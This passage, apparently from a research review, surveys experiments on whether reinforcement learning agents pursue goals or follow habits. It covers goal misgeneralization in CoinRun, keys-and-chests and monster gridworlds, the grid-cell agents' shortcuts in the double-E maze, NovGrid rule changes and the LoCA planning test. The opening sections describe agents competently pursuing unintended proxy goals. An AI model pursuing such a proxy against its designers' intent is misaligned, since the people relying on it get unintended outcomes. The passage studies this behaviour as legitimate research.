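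In the keys and chests game, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

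Langosco and colleagues describe this agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A habit of approaching anything that looks like a key explains the same behaviour. It also more directly explains the agent's attempts to reach the pictures, since the agent gains nothing from keys it already has. But an agent that wanted more keys and mistook the pictures for new ones would behave the same way.

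In CoinRun, the agent mostly ran past the moved coin to the right-hand end of the level. The coin still had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Their training method uses an actor network, which chooses moves, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made that wall permeable. If the actor were pursuing the positions the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the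 wall.

This experiment comes close to a withheld-affordance experiment, because the agent trained from scratch with a solid wall and only later had a way through it. But the experiment compared two possible goals, and a habit of pressing right predicts the result as well as a goal of moving right. To separate the habit from the goal, we could build a level in which the agent has to go left through a newly opened door to reach the right-hand end. An agent that wants to be further right and understands the door should go left first, while an agent with a habit of pressing right should get stuck.

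Langosco and colleagues do have a formal test for habit, since their definition of goal misgeneralization borrows the agent and device likelihoods. The agent must earn a low reward in the new situation, and the agent description must give its moves a higher probability than the device description does. They tried this out on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld, with every accessible square as a possible goal:

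- A path that always led to where the goal had been in training, ignoring its new position, scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device.
- A path from a script that had memorised one route, and wandered at random until it crossed that route, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. Its probability of being an agent was about 7 per cent.

The method therefore worked on examples designed to be clear. The researchers did not apply it to the trained CoinRun and keys-and-chests agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Their argument that those agents pursued goals depends on how competent the behaviour looked.

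In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their gridworlds, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields protect against monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

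Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the task well, even if the agent does not represent the goal internally. This definition is reasonable for identifying competent behaviour that the designers did not want, which is their purpose. But an agent that collects shields out of habit also meets it, and a nearest-neighbour predictor would have predicted that the agent would keep collecting them. These experiments are good evidence that an agent can be skilled at the wrong thing, but much weaker evidence that it chooses its actions to bring about an outcome.

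### Why the goal needs a name

Alex Turner's complaint about goals fitted after the fact applies to another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. "It wants the line" and "it wants the yellow thing" fit the training equally well, but only the second predicted that the agent would usually choose the gem.

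McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a general version of Turner's point. For every deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random), some combination of environment and goal makes that policy the single best one. Even the wall-following triangle was pursuing some goal perfectly. The agent description scored worse on that trajectory because its list of goals contained only the four balloons. Given this proof, McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

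Listing several candidate goals instead of naming one is fair, but it lowers the score. In the six-move example, naming the magenta balloon in advance gives 1/7, and spreading the probability over four balloons gives 1/28. With 400 squares as equally likely goals, the guaranteed score is only 1/2800, which is still higher than 1/4096 but far lower than the 1/84 that the device scores in the corridor.

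How the experimenter defines the goal can also change the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reran the keys and chests experiment with a proxy goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal would collect keys a little too early but would still open the chests, so it would be hard to distinguish from an agent that only wanted chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would take long detours for keys, which makes these levels much more useful for comparing the two goals.

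The score also needs to distinguish pursuing the cheese from avoiding it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy by how accurately someone could predict it from a stated utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The basic measure is never negative, even for a policy that does worse than random at the stated goal, such as one that reliably avoids the cheese. The paper offers a version that gives such a policy a negative score.

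### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

Naming the goal doesn't satisfy critics who think the result depends on who names it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to make several arbitrary choices before calling anything an agent, including where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A reward function that gives zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour.

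*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a related argument about a mouse that seems to want cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and an observer could add detail to the goal indefinitely. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random is pursuing cheese as well as it can. On this view, a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

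These arguments are strong against the claim that an agent simply has a goal. Orseau and colleagues largely accept them, since they call their own probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. The log-score comparison also depends on the observer, who chooses the list of goals, the similarity measure and the slip rate, and a different habit predictor could reverse the result.

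However, the narrower claim that one stated prediction scored better than the other still holds. Once the experimenter has written down both sets of probabilities, anyone who has them and the record of the agent's moves will calculate the same scores. Someone who thinks the habit predictor was too weak can propose a better one and test it on new training seeds. Even if the new one beats the goal predictor, that would not show that the first calculation was wrong.

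The mouse without cheese causes little trouble here. If every move is equally good for getting cheese, the goal predictor has to give every move the same probability, so it does no better than chance. How specifically to describe the goal is still a problem, but the choice of test can address it. "Wants cheese" and "wants food" get the same score in a maze where cheese is the only food, so an experimenter who wants to distinguish them has to add another food, such as bread.

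Both groups of critics allow for this use. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing between frames, but think it still needs a formal treatment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without taking a position on whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

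## A maze agent and the corridor that was closed throughout training

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) gave trained agents two shortcut tests modelled on rodent experiments. In one maze, the shortest corridor to the goal stayed shut through a billion steps of training and opened only for the test.

The group, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, wanted to test a theory about mammal brains. Grid cells are neurons that fire at many places in a room, arranged in a regular hexagonal lattice, whereas place cells usually fire at only one or a few. According to the theory, an animal can work out the straight-line distance and direction to a goal by comparing its grid cells' current activity with their remembered activity at the goal, even if the line crosses ground it has never visited. This is called vector-based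 navigation.

In one dimension, the calculation works like arithmetic with remainders. Suppose the squares of a corridor are numbered from 0 to 7, and one group of cells repeats its activity every 3 squares and another every 5. Square 2 has the code (2, 2), its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, and square 6 has the code (0, 1). To get from the first code to the second, the cycle of 3 must advance by 1 and the cycle of 5 by 4. The only move within the corridor that does both is four squares forward. A network that has learned this subtraction from some pairs of squares may also get it right for pairs it has never travelled between.

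### What each agent received

Banino and colleagues compared three agents that saw the maze in first person and chose among six movements. The simplest, a standard reinforcement learning agent named A3C after its training algorithm, received the images but no code for its location.

The place-cell agent also received the current activity of simulated place cells, which the simulator computed from the agent's true position, and the activity recorded when the agent last reached the goal.

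The grid-cell agent had to estimate its own position. A separate "grid network" received noisy readings of the agent's speed and rate of turning and, about 5 per cent of the time, a position estimate based on the image. It learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells. The activity in one of its layers, which the paper calls the grid code, went to the policy network that chose the agent's movements. In a simple square arena, 21.4 per cent of the units in that layer looked like grid cells.

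The designers also gave the grid-cell agent a memory for the goal. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program stored the current grid code and fed it to the policy network at every later step. Until the first visit in an episode, this input was all zeros. Storing a code changes no weights, so an agent with frozen weights could still learn where the goal was from a single visit. In training, the policy had to learn how to move, given one code for the agent's current position and another for the goal.

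Much of the agent's skill depended on this memory. In the square arena, the grid-cell agent scored 289 on average. A version trained without the goal code scored 123.22, not far above A3C's 112.06.

### The double-E maze

The double-E maze has a central room with three corridors on each side. In each episode, the goal is placed at random at the bottom left or bottom right. Banino and colleagues kept the bottom corridor on each side, which offered the shortest route, closed at both ends throughout training, so the agents could not enter it or see inside. On each side, either the top or the middle corridor was open, selected at random again each time the agent reached the goal. Training lasted 10⁹ steps, or about 185,000 episodes of 90 seconds each.

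For the test, the experimenters froze the weights and started the agent in the middle of the central room. It had to reach the goal once by an old route, and then every corridor opened for the rest of the episode. Each agent had 100 test episodes.

The effect sizes below are differences between two agents' average scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation of those scores.

| Comparison | In training | At test |
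|---|---|---|
| Grid-cell agent over place-cell agent | 0.27 | 1.89 |
| Grid-cell agent over A3C | 2.99 | 12.77 |
| Place-cell agent over A3C | 2.92 | 14.87 |

The grid-cell agent clearly preferred the newly opened corridor, while the other two kept following the longer routes they had learned. The place-cell agent has a larger lead over A3C at test than the grid-cell agent does, but only because the lead is divided by the variation in scores, and the place-cell agent's scores varied less from episode to episode.

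Banino and colleagues say that the grid-cell and place-cell agents did not differ significantly in training, but their 95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.24 to 0.29, excludes zero. That interval looks too narrow. If each agent had 100 episodes, the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 and an interval from about −0.01 to 0.55, which fits their claim. The same calculation gives an interval of about 1.6 to 2.2 for the difference at test, so that difference is still significant.

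This makes the double-E maze a good comparison. The two agents were about equally good at reaching the goal, and both had a record of its location, but they behaved differently once a shorter route opened. Someone who concluded from watching them in training that both wanted to reach the goal quickly would have been right about only one.

The place-cell agent may still have "wanted" the goal in some sense but failed to recognise that the new corridor led there. Each of its simulated place cells responded to a small area, so the codes for two distant spots had almost nothing in common, and the agent could not find the direction from one to the other by comparing them. The maze also had only two goal positions, so an agent could do well in training by treating the goal code as a label for "left" or "right" and learning the open routes on each side. Such an agent would have no reason to try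 the bottom corridor.

The experiment has several parts of a full withheld-affordance design. The agents trained in the test maze itself, closed doors kept them out of the bottom corridors throughout training, and their weights stayed frozen at test. The theory of vector-based navigation predicted in general terms that the grid-cell agent would take shortcuts. But Banino and colleagues give no probabilities for the agents' choices and no prediction based on similarity to the training data. They trained 60 copies of each agent, with different random starts and settings, but do not say how many they tested in this maze.

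### Five doors

The other test was a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze. Five evenly spaced corridors ran between the start and the goal, each with a door at the end nearer the start. In each episode, only door 5 was open until the agent first reached the goal. Then all five doors opened, the program returned the agent to the start, and the agent could make more trips until time ran out.

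The average scores were 124.1 for the grid-cell agent, 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for A3C. Each arrival earned ten points, so the grid-cell agent arrived about twelve times per episode and the other two about six times each. The grid-cell agent preferred the doors that offered the most direct routes.

Tolman's rats had practised a single route before they saw the new arms. These agents were trained on "goal-doors", in which every episode had a new maze and its doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. The sunburst test therefore gave them a familiar task in a new layout. After they reached the goal, the doors changed and they had to find a way back. Only the double-E maze withheld a particular route, and even there the agents had often seen other doors open after they reached the goal.

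The low scores of the other two agents are also hard to interpret, because these agents may have been worse at mazes in general. In the goal-doors mazes, the place-cell agent already averaged only 90.53 and A3C 48.69, compared with 284.30 for the grid-cell agent. The double-E comparison between the grid-cell and place-cell agents mostly avoids this problem because the two started out about equal.

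### Changing and damaging the goal code

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the stored goal code directed the agent. They froze the weights of an agent trained in the square arena and let it reach the goal six times. Then they replaced the stored code with the grid code for a random spot the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that spot and circled it, much as a rat in a water maze circles the place where a hidden platform used to be.

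This is strong evidence that the stored code sets the destination. The room and the real goal stayed where they were, so an agent that had only got used to running to the real goal should have kept going there. But the arena had no inner walls, so the agent never had to choose between routes, and the result is much weaker evidence about how it chooses one.

In a separate experiment they silenced parts of the goal code. A network that has always had a complete code might fail badly when any part of it goes missing, so they trained an agent with a random 20 per cent of the goal code's units switched off, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. They then silenced a quarter of the units in the trained agent:

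- With the most grid-like units silenced, the agent scored 126.1.
- With units chosen at random silenced, sparing those that signalled the agent's heading, it scored 152.5.
- With units silenced that were active in several patches of the arena but were not grid-like, it scored 151.7.

Silencing the grid-like units therefore did more damage than silencing random units, but the score was only about 17 per cent lower (effect size 0.38). Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the agent had learned in training to cope with missing units.

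They also used linear regression to try to recover the distance and direction of the goal from the policy network's activity. Both were easier to recover from the grid-cell agent than from the place-cell agent, and silencing the grid-like units made distance harder to recover. The policy network evidently had the information needed to head straight to a goal, but comparing the lengths of two routes around a wall would require more.

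### Heading for the goal or planning a route

The agent could be taking the shortcuts using a fairly simple learned skill: turn towards the remembered goal and go through the open door closest to that direction. In double-E training, only one corridor on each side was open at a time, so this rule would always lead to it. At test, with three corridors open, the same rule leads to the bottom one. The agent can follow it without working out what the new opening makes possible or how long any route is.

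Banino and colleagues describe the agent in similar terms, as combining vector-based navigation with a strategy for getting around barriers. The agent had gone through open doors towards remembered places many thousands of times. A data-similarity predictor that matched situations by position in the maze would have predicted that it would keep using the top and middle corridors. One that matched them by what was directly in front of the agent and where the goal lay from there would have predicted the shortcut. The result counts against the first predictor but is consistent with the second.

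One of the paper's figures maps the grid-cell agent's estimates of future reward across a maze larger than any it had trained in. The estimates roughly follow the straight-line distance to the goal, whereas a route planner's estimates, with discounting, should follow the walking distance. This is a further but weak hint that the agent doesn't plan routes, because the two distances are often similar in a maze with many openings.

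We could separate the two explanations by adding a dead end that leads toward the goal. We would open the near door of the bottom corridor, keep its far door shut, and let the agent walk in and see the shut door before the choice we measure, because even a perfect planner might try the corridor without knowing it was blocked. An agent that simply heads toward the goal should enter the dead end again, while one that plans a route should take a longer corridor that reaches the goal.

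A useful companion test is to add a new passage that first leads away from the goal but is shorter overall, taking, say, 10 steps where the old corridor, which starts toward the goal, takes 16. An agent that has seen both layouts and compares their lengths should choose the new passage, while one that follows its sense of direction should stick with the old corridor. Training would have to exclude dead ends and detours of this kind, or the agent could learn to handle them as another practised skill.

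The double-E maze contained a partial check for novelty seeking. When the bottom corridor on the goal's side opened, so did the one on the other side, which was just as new but led away from the goal. An agent drawn to new openings should have gone into both. The published counts are broken down by corridor (first, second and third) but not by side, though an agent that often went the wrong way would have struggled to score well.

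The false goal code could also be more informative in this maze than in the open arena. The experimenter could store the code for a spot at the top left, where the goal had never been. An agent that reads the code as a location should head there, while one that learned to use it only as a label for one of two sides should go to a bottom corner or behave erratically.

### Whether the grid units explain the shortcuts

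Banino told Quanta Magazine (2018) that the work gave a proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts. Banino, Kumaran and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), that the grid units "spontaneously emerged" when a network learned path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own movements. They had retrained that network 100 times and found grid-like units every time, in about 23 per cent of the layer on average. The units did not appear without dropout, a technique that randomly silenced half of the layer at each training step.

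Later researchers questioned how spontaneously grid-like activity emerged. In the 2022 conference paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying their design and training settings. Most learned to track their position to within 10 cm, but few developed even one unit that passed a test for grid-like activity.

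Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks trained to report coordinates or predict simple bell-shaped place cells did not develop grids. Grids appeared only when each target cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, which real place cells lack, and only for particular shapes of peak and ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells more varied sizes and several firing areas each, as in real brains, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grids.

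Banino and colleagues used the bell-shaped target with dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that this setup produces no grids without dropout. They also cite an earlier critique by Sorscher and colleagues, who found the hexagonal patterns in the DeepMind network indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise. Such noise is random activity with the fine detail smoothed away, and the remaining blobs can look regularly spaced by chance. If that is right, many of the "grid cells" may not have been grid cells in any useful sense.

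Other groups have produced grid-like units, though often with some tuning. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, replicated them in navigation networks "under a proper setting of training parameters". Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, conclude from a review of the field that networks reliably learn grid cells when they have to track position, encode it well and keep their activity low and non-negative. It is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. They also describe networks that developed grid cells but could track their position without them, because another population of cells tracked it. Finding grid-like units in an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent navigates with them.

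This makes the explanation for the agent's behaviour in the double-E maze less certain, though not the behaviour itself. The grid-cell agent's advantage may come from some other property of its location code, such as an overlap between the codes for distant places that makes directions easier to compute. The lesion results only modestly favour the grid-like units. Another comparison suggests that the format of the code matters. When Banino and colleagues gave an agent the grid network's place-cell predictions instead of its grid code, the agent did substantially worse in the multi-room mazes, although both signals came from the same kind of network.

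Banino and colleagues said they could not release the code for their reinforcement learning agents because it relied on proprietary components. To repeat the lesions or add a dead end to the double-E maze, an outside group would have to rebuild the agents from the published description.

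## Gridworlds and Minecraft-like worlds whose rules change after training

The double-E maze tested one change in one custom-built world. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general tool that can change the rules of many gridworlds partway through an experiment. The tool is a wrapper, or layer of software, around MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds with keys, doors, lava and a goal square. The experimenter picks an episode number, and from that episode on, the wrapper builds every level under the new rules. The agent gets no notice of the change.

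The number of actions, the size and shape of the observations, and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same, so the same network can keep running after the rules change without new, untrained outputs. But the effect of an action can change, and the agent may see situations that never came up in training.

### Barrier, delta and shortcut changes

Balloch and colleagues classify changes by their effect on the shortest solution:

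- A barrier change makes it longer. For example, a door that used to need one key now needs two.
- A delta change leaves its length the same. A door that used to open with the yellow key now needs the blue one.
- A shortcut change makes it shorter. A door that used to be locked no longer needs a key.

Shortcut changes are the closest to a withheld affordance, because the old route still works and the agent can ignore the new one. A delta change also introduces something new, since the blue key never opened the door in training, but it removes the old solution, so an agent that changes its behaviour may just be reacting to failure.

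NovGrid comes with four measurements. "Resilience", the only zero-shot test among them, is how much better the trained agent does than a random one after the change, before any further learning. "One-shot adaptive performance" is how well it does after one episode in the changed world. "Adaptive efficiency" is the number of steps performance takes to level off again, and "asymptotic adaptive performance" is that final level.

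To demonstrate these measurements, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common model-free method, in a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, they changed which key opened the door. The agent's resilience was only 0.05, on a scale where a random agent scores zero and a perfect one would score just under 1. After one episode of further learning, it scored 0.22. Its reward leveled off after about 300,000 steps at about 0.8, lower than before the change. They do not say how many training seeds they ran.

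A resilience of 0.05 is weak evidence of habit because this network had no memory. A person whose yellow key stopped working would probably remember the failure and try the blue one. When the network stood at the locked door with the yellow key, it received the same observation after a failed attempt as before, so it chose its next action with the same probabilities. A memoryless agent pursuing the goal could easily get stuck in the same way.

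### The door that no longer needs a key

Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal behind it. The experimenter then leaves the door unlocked.

If the door looks the same as before, a nearest-neighbour imitator and a planner should both fetch the key, the imitator because it always has and the planner because it expects the door to be locked. Their behaviour should differ only if the agent can see that the door is unlocked and has reason to think that unlocked doors open without a key. The planner should then go straight to the door. An imitator that compares whole maps should still fetch the key, but one that compares only nearby squares might also go straight through if it had trained in other rooms with unlocked doors.

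A planner that is unsure whether the door is locked has to compare the steps it would save by skipping the key with the steps it would lose if it turned out to need it. Suppose the door is four steps from the start, the goal is four steps beyond the door, and the key is three steps from the start in the opposite direction. The practised route, which collects the key first, takes 3 + 7 + 4 = 14 steps, and the direct route takes 8. If the agent goes to the door first and finds it locked, it takes 4 steps to get there, 1 to try the door, 7 to reach the key, 7 to return and 4 to reach the goal, or 23 in total. If p is the probability that the door is unlocked, trying the door first takes fewer steps on average when 8p + 23(1 − p) < 14, which means p has to be above 60 per cent.

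Further training will not help an agent that never tries the door without the key. It fetches the key, the unlocked door opens just as the locked one did, and the agent collects its usual reward. A model-free agent therefore has no new reward to learn from, and a model-based agent has no failed prediction to correct. Balloch and colleagues warn that an agent that does not explore after this change may always go on looking for the key. The change is one of NovGrid's 11 built-in examples, but the experiment they report uses the swapped keys instead.

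### Lava that becomes harmless

In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested a rule change that opened a shortcut. Their 8-by-8 maze has a pool of lava along the side nearest the goal. In training, stepping on the lava ended the episode, so the agents learned to go around it. After the change, the lava looked the same but was safe to walk on.

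The researchers compared a PPO agent, DreamerV2, and their own system, WorldCloner. DreamerV2 learns a neural-network model of the world and trains its policy entirely on sequences simulated by that model. WorldCloner combines a PPO policy with a list of explicit rules.

Each WorldCloner rule consists of a condition, an action and an effect, for example "with the yellow key, in front of the locked door, unlocking opens the door". The program learns these rules from experience and can correct one after a single observation. After the agent converges, WorldCloner stops learning until its predictions fail repeatedly. It then updates the rules and retrains the policy on a mixture of 60 per cent real experience and 40 per cent simulated with the new rules. The other two agents kept learning throughout because neither could detect a change.

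The table gives the number of steps each agent took to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 2.25 million | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless (shortcut) | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |

DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the new key, but it did not find the way across the lava in 2.5 million steps. According to Balloch and colleagues, its model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so the policy trained on that model avoided the lava and never collected the experience that would have corrected the model. The other two agents found the way across because their behaviour still varied slightly, but even they took more than 25,000 steps to react. In Sutton and Barto's maze, Dyna-Q failed for the same reason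 as DreamerV2.

DreamerV2's failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a goal, since a planner whose model predicts that lava is deadly should also avoid it. PPO's success is equally weak evidence that it has a goal. PPO has no model of what lava does, and it could have found the shortcut by stepping onto the lava at random, earning slightly more reward, and becoming more likely to step there again.

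The reward also gave the agents very little reason to try the lava. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis that includes the WorldCloner work, gives the reward for reaching the goal in t steps as

1 − t / (10 × height × width)

In an 8-by-8 maze, the reward is 1 − t/640, where t is the number of steps taken. The PPO and WorldCloner agents averaged 0.972 (about 18 steps) before the change and 0.991 (about 6 steps) after adapting. The shortcut eliminated two-thirds of the steps but raised the reward by only 0.019.

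Suppose a planner maximizes reward only in the current episode. If death earns nothing, stepping on the lava is worthwhile when 0.991p > 0.972, where p is the planner's probability that the lava is safe. So p must be above 98 per cent. If death instead subtracts a point, as one of the 2023 paper's figures indicates, p must be about 99 per cent. For the door above, 60 per cent was enough because a mistake there only wastes some steps.

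A planner that can use its discovery in later episodes has more reason to experiment. But if it puts the chance that the lava is safe at 1 per cent, it needs about 5,000 further episodes before the expected gain offsets the risk of losing one episode's reward. An agent that is pursuing the reward may therefore be sensible to avoid the lava.

### Whether the agents found the shortcut

The adaptation times for the harmless lava are hard to interpret. Balloch and colleagues count an agent as adapted once its average performance reaches 95 per cent of its final level. For a final reward of 0.991, that threshold is about 0.941. The old route already earned 0.972, so an agent that never touched the lava would meet it. The final rewards show that PPO and WorldCloner eventually used a shorter route, but their adaptation times of 139,000 and 83,000 steps may not show when they found it.

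The same problem probably affects a larger comparison in Balloch's thesis. He tested PPO in the gridworlds, alone and with each of ten exploration methods, using ten training seeds per version. These methods encourage an agent to try things that its current policy would not choose. On the harmless-lava test, six of the eleven versions have the same average adaptation time, 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, most likely because they passed the threshold at the first check. One of the six, GIRL, counted as having adapted in every run that had mastered the original maze, yet Balloch writes that it failed to find the shortcut consistently.

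The learning curves are more informative, because a reward above the old level means that the agent has found a shorter route. Balloch's reading of them is that the best exploration method depends on the kind of change:

- NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights. It adapted fastest to the swapped keys, in about 965,000 steps compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO, but did not reliably find the way across the lava.
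- DIAYN rewards the agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart. It was about average on the swapped keys but did well with the lava. Balloch suggests that the newly safe ground gave it room to develop further distinct skills.
- RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of situations, and did well on both.

Balloch's explanation for the difference is that a swapped key causes failures, which push the agent to explore, whereas harmless lava causes none. This is plausible, though the scores only modestly support ranking the methods on the lava test. On a measure that averages performance before and after the change, DIAYN scored 0.970 and plain PPO scored 0.966, so the extra exploration made little difference to total reward.

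He also notes that if the agents had explored less as training went on, as is common, most or even all of them might have ignored the shortcut. This is a serious problem for using these results as evidence about goals, because an experimenter could turn success into failure by changing the exploration schedule, without changing the task, the reward or the route the agent had learned.

Exploration can also produce a false success. Agents trained with DIAYN or RE3 earn extra reward for variety, so they may walk onto the lava even if it leads nowhere. To check for this, the experimenter could add a decoy pool on the side of the maze away from the goal and make both pools harmless at the same time. An agent that explores for variety should enter both about equally often, while one that explores to reach the goal sooner should mostly try the pool on the goal's side.

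### Minecraft-like worlds

NovelGridworlds (Goel and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a gridworld inspired by Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. Balloch and colleagues describe it as a way to study changes in how objects interact when an agent uses them. Three of its four creators later worked on *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a similar benchmark designed for agents that combine planning with learning. NovelGym lets experimenters build their own tasks and rule changes, for one agent or several.

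These worlds allow longer chains of actions, but an agent can miss a helpful change just as easily. Suppose a tool used to take two logs and now takes one. An agent that always gathers two logs before it starts will make the tool every time and may never learn that the second log was unnecessary. A planner that revises its rules only when a plan fails will also keep gathering two.

An agent with a built-in planner needs a goal to plan towards. If the designer supplies that goal, we know the agent has one without inferring it from behaviour. Such an agent can show how well planning copes with a changed rule, but it is poor evidence about whether training by reward alone produces an agent that pursues a goal.

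### A more useful measurement

The lava experiments have two elements of a full withheld-affordance design. The agents trained from scratch, and the simulator's rules prevented them from crossing the lava during training, so there is little doubt that the shortcut was withheld. However, neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis predicts how an agent pursuing a goal would behave differently from one relying on similarity to its training data. Both report how agents relearned once the lava was harmless, but neither gives a separate score for the frozen policy.

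NovGrid's resilience measurement could fill part of this gap, because it tests the agent before further learning. The experimenter would need to record the agent's route as well as its reward. In the door example above, skipping the key saves 6 steps, which raises the reward by less than 0.01 in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent's ordinary mistakes could easily hide a difference that small, but a record of whether it picked up the key would clearly show the change in route. The unlocked door would also have to look different from a locked one, and a separate test would have to show that the agent knows how to use an unlocked door.

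When the agent cannot see a change, experimenters should split the adaptation time at the agent's first successful use of the new option. The time before that use mostly measures exploration. The time from then until the agent uses the option regularly measures how long it takes to act on the discovery. WorldCloner's 83,000 steps could include 80,000 before the first crossing and 3,000 after it, or the reverse, which would be a very different result. An agent that plans with an accurate model should switch routes soon after one safe crossing, while a model-free agent will usually need many crossings.

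NovGrid's one-shot measurement is close to this, but it starts counting at the first episode after the change, whether or not the agent has encountered the new option. Starting the count when the agent first encounters the option would be fairer. The experimenter could also avoid waiting for that encounter by showing the agent the changed square before the choice being measured.

Another of NovGrid's shortcut changes avoids the waiting problem by making each forward move carry the agent two squares instead of one, so the agent encounters the change as soon as it walks down an open corridor. If its usual turning is three squares away, taking the action it learned for each square will carry it past the turning. An agent that has a memory and plans its route could notice that it now moves farther with each step and choose a turning two or four squares away instead.

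## Whether an agent can plan with what it has just learned

DreamerV2 never crossed the harmless lava, but it had no experience of safe lava to use in planning. A fairer test of planning lets the agent learn about a change in one part of its environment, then checks whether its behaviour changes in other parts. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this kind, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), modelled on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals.

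### The Local Change Adaptation test

The test world has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching an exit ends the episode and gives the only reward. Near T1 there is a one-way passage, and an agent that has gone through it cannot get back out.

1. The agent trains on task A, in which T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2, until everything it has learned has settled.
2. The experimenters lower T1's value to 1, which makes this task B. The agent keeps learning, but every episode starts beyond the one-way passage, so it sees only the area around T1.
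3. The agent continues learning task B from starting points all over the world. At regular intervals the experimenters pause the learning, start the agent about halfway between the exits, and count how often it reaches T2.

Van Seijen and colleagues first used a 25-by-4 gridworld with a discount factor of 0.97. From a square 12 steps from both exits, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹², or 2.78, in task A, and T2 is worth 1.39. In task B, T1 is worth only 0.69. The best direction therefore reverses across most of the grid, although the agent has seen the change only near T1. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for T2 from the first evaluation. A model-free agent has to walk to T1 from the middle again, collect the smaller reward, and gradually lower the values it has stored for the squares along the way.

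The score, called the LoCA regret, measures how much training the agent needs in phase 3:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in evaluation i that reach T2 within a time limit (40 steps in the gridworld), and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that always fails for the first 1,000 training steps and always succeeds afterward has a regret of 1,000. The table gives the average regret, in thousands, over ten runs and includes the same agents trained on task B from scratch for comparison.

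| Agent | After phases 1 and 2 | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration on a learned model | 0.00 | 7.29 |
| Learned model with weak planning | 1.72 | 10.25 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 14.92 | 30.09 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.52 | 68.25 |

Value iteration uses the model to recalculate the value of every square. The weak planner learns the same kind of model, but at each step it recalculates only the value of the square it is on.

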